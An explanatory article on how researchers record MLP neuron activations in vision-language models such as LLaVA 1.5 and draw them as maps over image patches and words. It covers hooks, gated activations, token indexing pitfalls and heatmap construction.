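# Visualising neuron activations over image patches and words in multimodal transformers

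## What is a neuron in a multimodal transformer, and what does it do at each token?

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that processes images and text together. Given a photograph and a question, it can produce a written answer. It contains hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron has a number, called its activation, at every small patch of the image and every word or piece of a word in the text. Researchers record one neuron's activations and draw them as a heatmap over the image and as colours on the words. This drawing, called a neuron map, is meant to suggest what the neuron responds to.

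*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) shows a neuron in LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model whose weights anyone can download, that is active on doughnuts in both a photograph and the text describing it. The photograph shows a pile of pink frosted doughnuts on a plate, with two people in the background, and the description is a few sentences long. A mask over the photograph is more transparent where the neuron's activation is higher, so the doughnuts show through. The words of the description have a green background that darkens with the activation, and it is dark on the text about doughnuts. The model's vocabulary has no entry for "doughnuts", so the word appears as four pieces, "d", "ough", "n" and "uts".

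The model's architecture lets one neuron have activation values at both image patches and words. This is easiest to understand by following an image and a question through the model.

### From an image and a question to one sequence

LLaVA has a vision encoder, a language model and a small module between them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, still treats it as the minimal template for building a visual assistant around a language model.

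The vision encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder divides the image into small squares called patches and processes each one as a unit. In LLaVA 1.5, the image is 336 by 336 pixels and each patch is 14 by 14, which gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. After 24 layers, the encoder outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch.

The language model cannot use these vectors directly because its own vectors have a different length and meaning, so a projector converts them. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a two-layer network for version 1.5 and got better results. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the projector in one version of the model converts 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers. For the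 question, a tokenizer splits the text into words and word pieces, and the model looks up a vector for each piece, of the same length as the converted image vectors.

The model then joins the two sets of vectors end to end. Each position in the resulting sequence is a token, called an image token if its vector came from the image and a text token otherwise. An image token has no word attached to it, but the language model applies the same weights to it as to a text token.

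In some models, those weights were trained on text before they were trained on images. LLaVA 1.5 uses the language model Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tuned version of Meta's text model Llama 2 (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024). For the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues first trained only the projector, on about 595,000 images with captions, while the language model stayed frozen. They compare this stage to training a visual tokenizer that suits the frozen model. They then trained the language model's weights together with the projector. It is therefore plausible that many neurons that respond to a particular subject in text first learned to do so from text, and that the projector learned to produce vectors that activate them, though the architecture alone does not prove this for any given neuron. Not all models were trained this way. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad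 and colleagues (2025) studied three models with the same general layout and point out that Gemma 3's language model was trained with visual prompts from the start, whereas Qwen2-VL's began as a text-only model.

### The residual stream

The language model in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron; many papers call the same thing a feed-forward network, or FFN). Each token carries a vector from layer to layer. A block does not replace this vector. It computes something from it and adds the result, as *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) lays out for language models in general. With $\mathbf{r}$ for the vector of one token as it enters a layer:

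$$\mathbf{r}' = \mathbf{r} + \text{attention output}, \qquad \mathbf{r}'' = \mathbf{r}' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{x} = \mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{r}')$$

Here "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size before the MLP block uses it. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's residual stream into a score for every possible next token, and uses these scores to choose the next one in its answer.

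Attention blocks move information between tokens, and are the only way information about the picture reaches the word "doughnuts". An MLP block works on one token at a time and has access to information from the others only if attention has already added it to that token's vector.

Attention in such a model uses a causal mask, which lets each token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token during training instead of learning to predict it. Because of the mask, the order of the prompt matters for neuron maps. In LLaVA's training data, the image is placed at random before or after the first question. If the image comes first, the question can't affect the image tokens, so every neuron has the same activations over the picture whatever the user asks. If the question comes first, those activations can change with it. The mask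 also applies among the image tokens, so within the language model an early patch receives nothing from a later one. However, the vision encoder has no such mask and has already mixed information across the whole image.

### What a neuron computes

The MLP block is where the neurons are. In its plain form the block multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The intermediate list of numbers is the hidden layer. It is typically four times as long as the token's vector, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A neuron is one unit of this hidden layer, and researchers name it by its layer and its index. Written out for neuron $j$, and leaving out the constant bias terms:

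$$a_j = \phi(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j a_j \mathbf{v}_j$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}_j$ holds the neuron's input weights. Its dot product with $\mathbf{x}$ is large when the token's vector points in a similar direction. The function $\phi$ may be ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, or GELU, a smoother version. The result $a_j$ is a single number called the activation. The vector $\mathbf{v}_j$ holds the output weights. It is the same at every token and for every input, and only the amount of it that the neuron adds to the residual stream varies.

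This way of dividing the block goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats $\mathbf{w}_j$ as a key, $\mathbf{v}_j$ as the value stored under it and the activation as a coefficient. The paper conjectures that a key captures a pattern in the input and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

LLaVA 1.5 does not use the plain form. Its language model has a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several gated versions against the plain one, cutting the number of hidden units by a third to pay for the extra matrix. The version called SwiGLU reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636 on held-out text, against 1.677 for ReLU. He had no explanation for why gating helps and put it down to "divine benevolence". The Llama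 models adopted SwiGLU all the same, and LLaVA 1.5 inherits it through Vicuna. For neuron $j$:

$$g_j = \mathbf{w}^{\text{gate}}_j \cdot \mathbf{x}, \qquad u_j = \mathbf{w}^{\text{up}}_j \cdot \mathbf{x}, \qquad a_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j)\, u_j, \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j a_j \mathbf{v}_j$$

SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies a number by its sigmoid: $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists the same expression for Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, where $a_j$ multiplies the neuron's fixed output vector.

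For example, if the gate is 3 and the up value is 2 (made-up values), the activation is about 5.7. If the up value is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7. With a gate of −6 and an up value of 2, it is roughly −0.03, so the neuron is practically off. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, but a gated neuron's can be strongly negative, and the neuron then subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress this point in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They also found cases where SiLU's small negative values matter, so treating it as a soft version of ReLU is not always safe. Studies differ in whether they record the gate, the up value or the product.

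Gerstner and Schütze compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 language models, mainly to study how what a neuron detects relates to what it adds. The models included the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, from which the smaller LLaVA 1.5 descends. Some neurons, which they call enrichment neurons, detect a direction in the residual stream and add more of it. They found these mostly in the early and middle layers. Depletion neurons detect a direction and remove it, and are more common towards the last layers. The models were text-only, so the proportions may differ in a vision-language model. Even so, the doughnut map shows only how strongly the neuron responds to its input at each patch. The neuron might be strengthening a representation of doughnuts, weakening it, or adding something only loosely related, and the map would look the same.

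The MLP block runs separately at each token, so a neuron has one activation per token. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 352,256 in all. An input of one photograph and a paragraph, with 576 image tokens and 100 text tokens, produces about 238 million activations (32 layers × 676 tokens × 11,008 neurons). A map of one neuron uses 676 of them, placing the 576 image values at their positions in the 24 by 24 grid and the other 100 on the words.

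Nikankin and colleagues go further and treat the same neuron at two different tokens as two different components when they search for the components that carry out a task. Those they found for visual tasks made up 15% of all components on average, compared with 7% for the matching text tasks. They attribute the difference to images having more tokens.

### Why the neuron must receive both kinds of token

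CLIP on its own could not produce the doughnut map. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes models of its type as a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images. A neuron in the image encoder has an activation at every patch but at no word, and a neuron in the text encoder has one at every word but at no patch. CLIP connects the two encoders only at the end, when it compares one vector for the whole image with one for the whole text. A researcher can still find an image neuron and a text neuron that both respond to doughnuts, but they are separate neurons, and the researcher has to justify matching them.

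The same limit applies to LLaVA's vision encoder and projector, since no text passes through either. It also applies to some other ways of connecting images to a language model. In Flamingo, an earlier DeepMind model, extra attention layers bring in image information from outside the sequence. The image has no positions in that sequence, so the language model's neurons have activations only at text tokens. Neuron maps over both modalities therefore depend on the joint sequence and on the MLP neurons of the language model that processes it.

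### Attention maps and saliency maps

Attention maps and saliency maps are heatmaps that look much like neuron maps but measure different things. An attention map shows, for one token and one attention head, how much weight the head gives to each of the other tokens when it collects information from them. Lin and colleagues cite several studies which found that attention weights should not be equated with an explanation of what the model does. A saliency map shows how strongly each patch influences a particular output, such as the word "doughnuts" in the answer, and is often computed using gradients. Xu and colleagues contrast their work with LVLM-Interpret, a tool that displays raw attention and relevancy maps (a form of saliency map). A neuron map shows the value of one unit at each position, without reference to a second token or an output, so a patch can be bright in it even if the model's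 answer would be identical without that patch.

### Other uses of the word "neuron"

Papers on vision-language models don't all define a neuron the same way. *Language-Specific Layer Matters* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a single column of the up matrix in a gated MLP, and counts it as activated when its gate value, after the nonlinear function, exceeds zero. These are the same units as in the definition above, 11,008 per layer in the smaller LLaVA 1.5, but the activation criterion ignores the up value. A neuron with a gate value of 3 and an up value of 0 therefore counts as active even though it adds nothing to the residual stream.

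*Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a more distant definition, in which a neuron is one coordinate of the residual stream, the hidden state that each layer passes on. Such a coordinate has a value at every image and text token, so one could map it just as easily, but it has no input weights or output vector of its own. Its value at a patch is the sum of contributions from every attention and MLP block up to that layer. This paper and that of Xu and colleagues both include experiments on LLaVA 1.5, but "neuron 500 of layer 10" would refer to unrelated numbers in the two papers.

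## How are a neuron's activations recorded at every image and text token?

To record a neuron's activations, a researcher runs the model on an image and a text and copies the numbers in its MLP blocks as the model computes them. This must happen during the run because the model discards the numbers after using them. The code is short, but it is easy to copy the wrong number or match a value with the wrong token, and these mistakes often produce no error message.

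### Building the prompt and finding the image tokens

A vision-language model works best on input in the format used in its training. Many researchers run open-weight models with Hugging Face's Transformers library. *LLaVa*, the library's page on the model of that name, gives the format for version 1.5 of that model: a label for the user's turn, a placeholder for the image, a line break, the question, and a label for the assistant's turn. Other models have other formats, so researchers usually pass the conversation to a library function that applies the right template. Without the template, the model still runs, but its activations come from a kind of input it rarely or never had in training.

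The placeholder is an entry in the model's vocabulary, number 32,000 by default. The library repeats it 576 times, once for every image token, and the model later replaces the copies with the projector's output. The researcher finds the image tokens' positions by searching the list of token numbers for the placeholder's number. The other positions hold the words of the text, the template's labels and special tokens, such as the marker at the start of the sequence.

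The number of image tokens depends on the model. Gemma 3 resizes an image to 896 by 896 pixels and reduces it to 256 tokens, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Llama-3.2-Vision has no image tokens in its text sequence, so the procedure yields values only at text tokens. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists it as a model with dedicated cross-attention layers for the image, similar to Flamingo's.

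### Attaching a hook

Most open-weight models run in PyTorch, a programming library that builds a network out of named modules. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen module runs. A forward hook receives the module's input and output after the module runs, and a forward pre-hook receives the module's input before it runs.

In LLaVA 1.5, the weights of each MLP block sit in three modules: the gate projection, the up projection and the down-projection, which holds the neurons' output vectors. The input to the down-projection is the full list of 11,008 activations for that layer, at every token in the sequence. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a model that controls robots, uses a pre-hook at exactly this place. In pseudocode, for a text that already exists:

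```
inputs   = apply_template(image, question, answer)
is_image = (inputs.token_numbers == placeholder_number)

for each layer in the language model:
    before layer.mlp.down_proj runs:
        recorded[layer] = copy of its input    # 1 x tokens x 11,008

run the model on inputs, without computing gradients
remove all hooks

a = recorded[10][0, :, 500]      # neuron 500 of layer 10
image_values = a[is_image]       # 576 numbers, one per image token
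text_values  = a[not is_image]   # one number per remaining token
```

The copy should go to the computer's main memory, since the graphics card would soon fill up. The hooks should be removed after each run because a leftover hook would keep recording values during the next one. If the hook is in the right place, multiplying the recorded list by the down-projection's matrix should reproduce the MLP block's output, apart from rounding.

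### Gate output or product

The pre-hook above records the product of the two branches. A hook on the activation function (SiLU) records only the gate branch's output, which can have the opposite sign from the product. Suppose a neuron's gate value is 3 and its up value is −0.5 at some token. SiLU turns the 3 into 2.86, and the product is 2.86 × −0.5 = −1.43. This token would appear bright on a map of gate outputs but negative on a map of products, or blank if the software sets negative values to zero.

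Only the product of the gate output and the up value shows how much of its output vector the neuron adds or subtracts. The gate output is easier to draw because it never falls below about −0.28, but it leaves out the up value. It can also rank tokens differently from the product. For example, a token with a gate output of 2 and an up value of 3 has a product of 6, while one with a gate output of 4 and an up value of 1 has a product of 4.

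Published studies record different numbers:

| Number | Where a hook finds it | Value in the example | Studies that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate value | output of the gate projection | 3 | *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* |
| Gate output | output of the activation function | 2.86 | Xu and colleagues; Fan and colleagues |
| Up value | output of the up projection | −0.5 | *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* |
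| Product | input to the down-projection | −1.43 | Zhou; *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* |

*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) records the outputs of the gate, up and down projections separately at every token. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) looks for neurons in Qwen2.5-VL that matter for recognising emotions, and describes them as the MLP's intermediate coordinates after gating, which are the products of the activated gate output and the up-projection output.

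The entry for Xu and colleagues relies on their description of the activation as "the output from the activation function of the FFN layers". In a gated MLP this literally means the gate output, though authors sometimes use such wording loosely for the products that make up the whole hidden layer. The difference matters for their maps because they later set negative values to zero. This removes almost nothing from gate outputs, but with products it would remove every case in which the neuron strongly subtracts its output vector. If the literal reading is right, the doughnut map shows where the neuron's gate is open, and the neuron could be adding its output vector at some bright patches and subtracting it at others.

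A researcher with enough storage space can save the gate output and the up value separately and multiply them later. Neither can be recovered from the product alone.

Another easy mistake is to record the MLP block's output and treat it as the neurons' activations. In the smaller LLaVA 1.5 model, this output is 4,096 numbers per token, each a weighted sum over all 11,008 neurons, so individual activations can't be recovered from it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) records this output, among other things, for its own purposes.

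### Tools for vision-language models

For a single model, writing the hooks by hand is often quickest. Several open-source tools save this work when a study covers more than one model.

*From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLM-Lens, a tool that supports 16 base models and more than 30 variants, including LLaVA, InternVL, Molmo and Qwen2-VL. The user lists the modules of interest in a configuration file, and the tool runs the model, saves those modules' outputs in a database and removes its hooks. It can also print the names of all the modules in a model, which is useful with other tools too. Neuron maps need the product of the activation function's output and the up projection's output, but no module in the Transformers code for LLaVA outputs that product, so the user would have to save both outputs and multiply them.

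TransformerLens is an older library for text models. In 2025, Sheta and colleagues judged that extending it to images would take substantial engineering. At the time, the library contained its own rewritten version of each model it supported. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a redesign that instead wraps the original Hugging Face model and gives the hooks uniform names across models. The new version supports 48 architectures, including LLaVA. Its documentation page *transformer_lens.benchmarks.multimodal module* describes a test of whether the function that runs a model and stores its activations works when the input includes an image.

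Neo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present *Spectra*, a library for Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA 1.5 and SmolVLM. They argue that existing tools for such models do little more than save and probe activations. Making a neuron map only requires saving activations. Spectra's additional functions, such as replacing an internal value with one from another run, are used to test whether a component affects the output.

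The nnsight library works with any PyTorch model. The user writes ordinary code that refers to an internal value, and the library runs that code when the model computes the value. It can also read values at each step of text generation and run some models remotely when they are too large for the user's machine. Its introductory examples use text models, so a user has to look up the module names in a vision-language model.

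### Reading a finished text and recording during generation

The pseudocode assumes the text is already complete. The image, question and answer enter the model together, so the hook runs once per layer and the resulting array has a row for every token.

When the model writes the answer itself, the hook records the values over several passes. The first pass processes the whole prompt, including the image tokens, and produces the first token of the answer. Each later pass produces one more token. The model caches what its attention blocks need from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing it, and Hugging Face specifies that the input should then contain only the tokens the model has not yet processed. For a 600-token prompt, the hook first receives a 1 × 600 × 11,008 array, then a series of 1 × 1 × 11,008 arrays.

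A hook that overwrites its previous value, like the one in the pseudocode, will therefore end up with a single token. OpenVLA produces several tokens for each robot movement, and *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* deliberately keeps only the final pass, which usually contains one token and nothing from the image or the instruction. That is enough to monitor the robot for failures, but to build a neuron map, the hook must append each new array to a list.

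Researchers can also easily mislabel activations by one token. Suppose the model is writing "doughnuts" and has produced the piece "d". The next pass processes "d" and produces "ough", so its activations belong to "d". A researcher who labels each pass with the token it produced will shift the colours one word piece to the right. The last token of the answer has no activations, since the model stops before processing it.

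Because of the causal mask, both methods give the same activations for the same token sequence, apart from small rounding differences. The simplest approach is therefore to let the model write its answer first and then run the complete text through it once. *Mirage Probes* extracts its activations in a pass over the full conversation, including the response.

The source of the text still matters because a caption written by a person or another model may contain words this model would not have generated. Its neurons' activations at those words show how it processes them as input, but are not evidence of what happens when it generates them.

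### Common indexing errors

Expanding the image placeholder causes the largest shifts in position. Some code, including the original LLaVA implementation, keeps a single placeholder in the list of token numbers and inserts the image vectors inside the model, so the recorded array is 575 positions longer than the list. A word after the image, at position 20 in the list, is at position 595 in the array, and a researcher who looks up position 20 in the array gets the value for an image token. Comparing the lengths of the list and the array before drawing anything catches this mistake.

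Hard-coded numbers can also cause errors. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Validating Attention Map Visualization for Visual Fading in LLaVA-1.5*, a user located the image by searching for token number 32,000 and taking 576 positions from there. A reply confirmed that this works for LLaVA 1.5 with one image, but advised getting the placeholder's number from the tokenizer. The same code would fail on Gemma 3, which has 256 image tokens, or on a prompt with two images. A later version of the script counts only the tokens after the image as text, so it omits the label of the user's turn and would omit a question placed before the image. The mask in the pseudocode avoids both problems.

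Some vision encoders produce a vector for the whole image as well as one for each patch. LLaVA usually drops the whole-image vector, but Hugging Face has a setting that keeps it, which would give 577 image tokens instead of 576. If the researcher then removes the last token rather than the whole-image vector, each value will be off by one patch. Other models surround the image with special tokens. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* (2026) describes an image format that has start and end markers and padding tokens as well as patches, and only the patches correspond to places in the picture.

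Padding also appears when a researcher runs several samples of different lengths at once. The software fills the shorter ones to a common length, and for generation Hugging Face recommends padding on the left, which moves their real tokens to the right. Attention ignores padding, but the MLP blocks still process it and the hook still records values for it. A search for a neuron's highest activation can then return a padding token. To prevent this, the researcher can use the attention mask, a list that marks which positions hold real tokens.

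Truncating a long input can remove some of the image placeholders, but the model usually then stops with an error.

### The recordings of Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues used 23,000 image-text pairs from LLaVA 1.5's training data. The images are photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, and the texts describe them in detail. They fed each pair to the 7-billion-parameter model and recorded the activations in all 32 layers. For each of the 352,256 neurons, they selected the 50 pairs on which it reached its highest values. They did the same with the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL 2.5, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total.

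They write that they fed the image and its text prompt to the model "for inference", but don't say whether the coloured words come from the dataset's description or from an answer the model wrote. Either way, the model had already trained on these samples, so the recordings don't show how its neurons behave on unfamiliar images.

Keeping all the values would take a lot of space. With 676 tokens per sample, as in the earlier example, and 2 bytes per number:

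$$352{,}256 \times 676 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.48 \text{ GB per sample}, \qquad 0.48 \text{ GB} \times 23{,}000 \approx 11 \text{ TB}$$

Keeping only the top 50 samples for each neuron, with its values at all 676 tokens, takes about 24 GB. Storing only the highest value and the sample's number for each of the 50 takes around 0.1 GB, but the model then has to be run again on those samples to produce a neuron's map. That takes 50 runs for one neuron and could mean rerunning most of the dataset for all of them.

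Studies that don't need maps often store averages instead. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* averages each module's output over the image tokens and, separately, over the text tokens. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* averages each layer's input and output over tokens to save storage across its 9,000 examples. An average over image tokens can show that a neuron responds more to pictures than to text, but it can't be turned into a map later because it doesn't keep the value at each position.

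### Missing values in mixture-of-experts models

In LLaVA 1.5 every neuron processes every token, but this is not true of mixture-of-experts models. Some or all of their layers replace the one large MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small network called the router selects a few experts for each token. In those layers, the model uses a neuron's activation only at the tokens that the router sends to that neuron's expert.

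Suppose a layer has 128 experts and the router selects 8 for each token. If it spread the tokens evenly, each neuron would have a value at about 42 of 676 tokens. The model would not compute the neuron's value at the other tokens, so their patches on the map would be blank. A zero would mean that the model ran the neuron and got no response, but the neuron might well have been active at a blank patch if the router had selected its expert. Software that fills the gaps with zeros hides this difference, so a map should show missing values in a separate colour, and an average should include only the tokens that reached the expert.

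Activations are also harder to record in mixture-of-experts models. Each expert typically receives only the tokens routed to it, packed together, so the researcher must also save the router's choices to match each activation to its token. Some implementations store all experts' weights in one large array, so there may be no separate down-projection to attach a hook to. Identifying a neuron requires its expert number as well as its layer and index. Some models have a shared expert that processes every token, so its neurons have activations at every position.

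The problem affects several current open-weight model families. NVIDIA's *Vision Language Models (VLMs)*, a list of models that its software supports, includes mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, as well as Meta's Llama 4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL, which are also mixture-of-experts models. The ordinary procedure works for the dense versions of Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, which have no experts.

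Some heatmaps of mixture-of-experts models show experts rather than neurons. Wu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Multimodal Processing*, converted dense multimodal models into mixture-of-experts models and drew heatmaps of how often each expert is active for text, images and audio. A bright cell means that the router selected an expert often. It doesn't show the value of any single neuron within that expert or a position in the image.

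## How are activations at image tokens turned into a map over the picture?

Recording one neuron gives a number for each image token. To draw a map, a researcher has to place each number on the part of the picture its token came from. This takes a few lines of code in LLaVA 1.5, which has one image token per patch and lists the patches row by row. Other models merge patches, cut the picture into tiles, or mix the whole picture into every token. Code written for LLaVA may still run on them and draw a plausible map with the values in the wrong places.

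### The standard recipe

The standard method comes from Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*. They identify neurons that contribute to a particular word in a caption, such as "hat", and map where in the picture these neurons are active. They arrange the activations at the image tokens in a square grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between known values. They lay the result over the image as a heatmap. They also draw a mask that keeps only the values above the 95th percentile.

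For LLaVA 1.5, with the list of image values from the earlier pseudocode, the recipe is:

```
grid = image_values arranged as 24 x 24, row by row
heat = grid enlarged to 336 x 336 by bilinear interpolation

draw the 336 x 336 image that the encoder received
draw heat on top of it, half transparent

mask = heat > 95th percentile of heat      # optional
```

The position of a token follows from its number $t$, counted from 0 among the image tokens:

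$$\text{row} = \lfloor t/24 \rfloor, \qquad \text{column} = t \bmod 24$$

Token 300 is in row 12 and column 12, because 300 = 12 × 24 + 12. Each patch is 14 pixels wide, so the token covers pixels 168 to 181 on both axes, just below and to the right of the centre.

Pan and colleagues used an earlier LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. This LLaVA resized each image to 224 by 224 pixels and had 256 image tokens, so their grid was 16 by 16. They write the MLP block with a single input weight matrix, although Llama 2's MLP block is gated. Their formula, like the description by Xu and colleagues, therefore leaves it unclear whether the maps show gate outputs or products.

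### Interpolation

LLaVA 1.5 provides 576 values per neuron, and the enlarged map has 112,896 pixels. Bilinear interpolation computes each pixel from the four nearest patch centres. If a pixel lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the left pair of centres to the right pair, and a fraction $\beta$ of the way from the upper pair to the lower pair, its value is:

$$v = (1-\alpha)(1-\beta)\,v_{\text{upper left}} + \alpha(1-\beta)\,v_{\text{upper right}} + (1-\alpha)\beta\,v_{\text{lower left}} + \alpha\beta\,v_{\text{lower right}}$$

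The map shows 5 halfway between two neighbouring patches with values 2 and 8, though the model never computed a value there. If token 300 has a high value and all its neighbours are zero, the map shows a soft spot about 28 pixels wide, twice the width of the patch. Several bright patches in a row merge into a smooth shape that can appear to follow the edge of a doughnut. The neuron has only one value per patch, so the map can't show whether the neuron distinguishes the doughnut's edge from the plate within a patch.

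A researcher can avoid this by drawing each patch as a square of a single colour. The result looks cruder but shows the map's actual resolution.

Interpolation can also move values slightly. PyTorch's function has a setting, off by default, that places the outermost patch centres on the edges of the image. This shifts values near the border outwards by about half a patch and leaves those in the middle in place.

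### The 95th-percentile mask

A mask that keeps everything above the 95th percentile marks 5% of the image, an area of about 29 patches in LLaVA 1.5, however strongly or weakly the neuron activates. If a neuron's values over a photograph all lie between 0.01 and 0.02, then for most purposes it isn't responding. The mask still marks the 5% of the picture with the highest values, which may happen to fall on an object.

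Because the mask covers a fixed share of the picture, its area also doesn't reflect the size of a real response. If a neuron is equally active over doughnuts that fill 40% of the picture, the mask shows about an eighth of them. If it responds to something that covers four patches, the mask also includes the area of about 25 others. The share changes only when many values are tied. For example, a ReLU neuron that is exactly zero almost everywhere can produce a smaller mask, but the gated neurons in LLaVA are rarely exactly zero.

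A threshold based on the neuron's values over many images avoids this problem, because the mask stays empty when the neuron's activations are low across the whole image. The heatmap has a similar problem if the software scales the colours to each image separately.

Pan and colleagues conclude that their neurons "reliably highlight the semantically pertinent areas". They support this with example pictures, such as a man in a yellow hat and an owl on a metal pole, but don't measure how much of each mask falls on the object. Such a measurement would need a baseline, because if an object fills 40% of a picture, a mask placed at random will on average have 40% of its area on the object.

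### Averages over several neurons

Many published heatmaps show an average over several neurons. For each word, Pan and colleagues average the top $k$ neurons, with $k$ from 1 to 1,000. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (Sato and Takagi, 2025) averages the five neurons whose activations change most when the object is removed from the picture.

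Very different sets of neurons can give the same average. Five neurons average 2 on a hat if one has a value of 10 and the other four have 0, or if all five have a value of 2. If one neuron responds to the brim of the hat and another to the face below it, the average covers the whole head, which neither neuron does alone. Positive and negative activations can also cancel out. Of the maps by Pan and colleagues, only those with $k = 1$ are neuron maps in the sense used here.

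Some heatmaps that look the same show attribution scores instead of activations. These scores estimate how much a neuron contributed to a given output. Sato and Takagi point out that Schwettmann and colleagues, in an earlier search for multimodal neurons, multiplied each activation by a gradient to get the scores they drew.

### Transparency instead of colour

In the doughnut map, Xu and colleagues showed the activations through the transparency of a mask over the photograph. If $s$ is the activation on their scale from 0 to 10, a simple version of this overlay would be:

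$$\text{pixel shown} = \frac{s}{10}\cdot\text{photograph} + \left(1-\frac{s}{10}\right)\cdot\text{mask colour}$$

At an activation of 8, the displayed colour would be 80% the photograph's and 20% the mask's. Bright regions keep their natural colours, so their contents are easier to recognise than in a heatmap.

The disadvantage is that the mask hides the regions where the neuron is inactive. A viewer who sees one uncovered doughnut can't tell whether the mask hides another. A hidden doughnut would suggest that the neuron responds to something more specific than doughnuts. Xu and colleagues therefore print the original photograph next to the masked one. Differences in brightness are also hard to judge, because a dark object under a dark mask looks almost the same at any activation.

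### Cropped and padded photographs

The grid covers the image the vision encoder received, which is often not the original photograph. For LLaVA 1.5, *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes padding the image to a square and resizing it to 336 by 336 pixels. Other setups crop the image to its central square instead.

Padding a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high to a square adds a strip of 80 pixels at the top and another at the bottom. After resizing, each strip takes up three rows of the grid, so 144 of the 576 image tokens cover only padding. If a researcher stretches the whole grid over the original photograph, the values for the photograph's top edge appear 60 pixels too low and those for its bottom edge 60 pixels too high. Values near the middle appear almost in the right place, so the mistake is easy to miss if the object is in the centre.

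Cropping to the central square causes the opposite problem, because no token covers the 80 pixels cut from both the left and the right. Stretching the grid over the full photograph spreads values into these strips and moves the values at the crop's edges 80 pixels outwards.

The simplest solution is to draw the map on the image the encoder received. To draw it on the original photograph, the researcher has to reverse the preprocessing, for example by removing the three padded rows at each end of the grid before enlarging the rest. If the software only squeezed the photograph into a square, stretching the grid back to the photograph's original shape is enough.

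### Four patches in one token: MiniGPT-4

MiniGPT-4, another early open model, has 64 image tokens in the version Sato and Takagi studied. Because 64 is a perfect square, the standard recipe would produce an 8 by 8 grid without raising an error. Sato and Takagi instead use 16 rows and 4 columns, because the model joins the vectors of four adjacent patches into one token.

The encoder's 256 patches form a 16 by 16 grid, and the model groups them in list order. *mini gpt4 llama v2*, a code file for a video version of the model, drops the whole-image vector and joins each group of four consecutive patch vectors. In a list that runs row by row, four consecutive patches lie side by side, so each token covers a strip a quarter of the picture wide and one patch high, or 56 by 14 pixels in a 224-pixel image.

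The two grids put token 5 in different places:

| Grid | Row and column, counted from 0 | Pixels across | Pixels down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 4 (correct) | row 1, column 1 | 56–111 | 14–27 |
| 8 by 8 (wrong) | row 0, column 5 | 140–167 | 0–27 |

The token belongs in the left half of the picture, but the wrong grid draws it in the right half. The same error occurs throughout the map because each row of the 8 by 8 grid holds two rows of the correct grid side by side. Vertical positions are roughly right, but a tall object at the left edge appears twice, once at the left edge and once in the middle.

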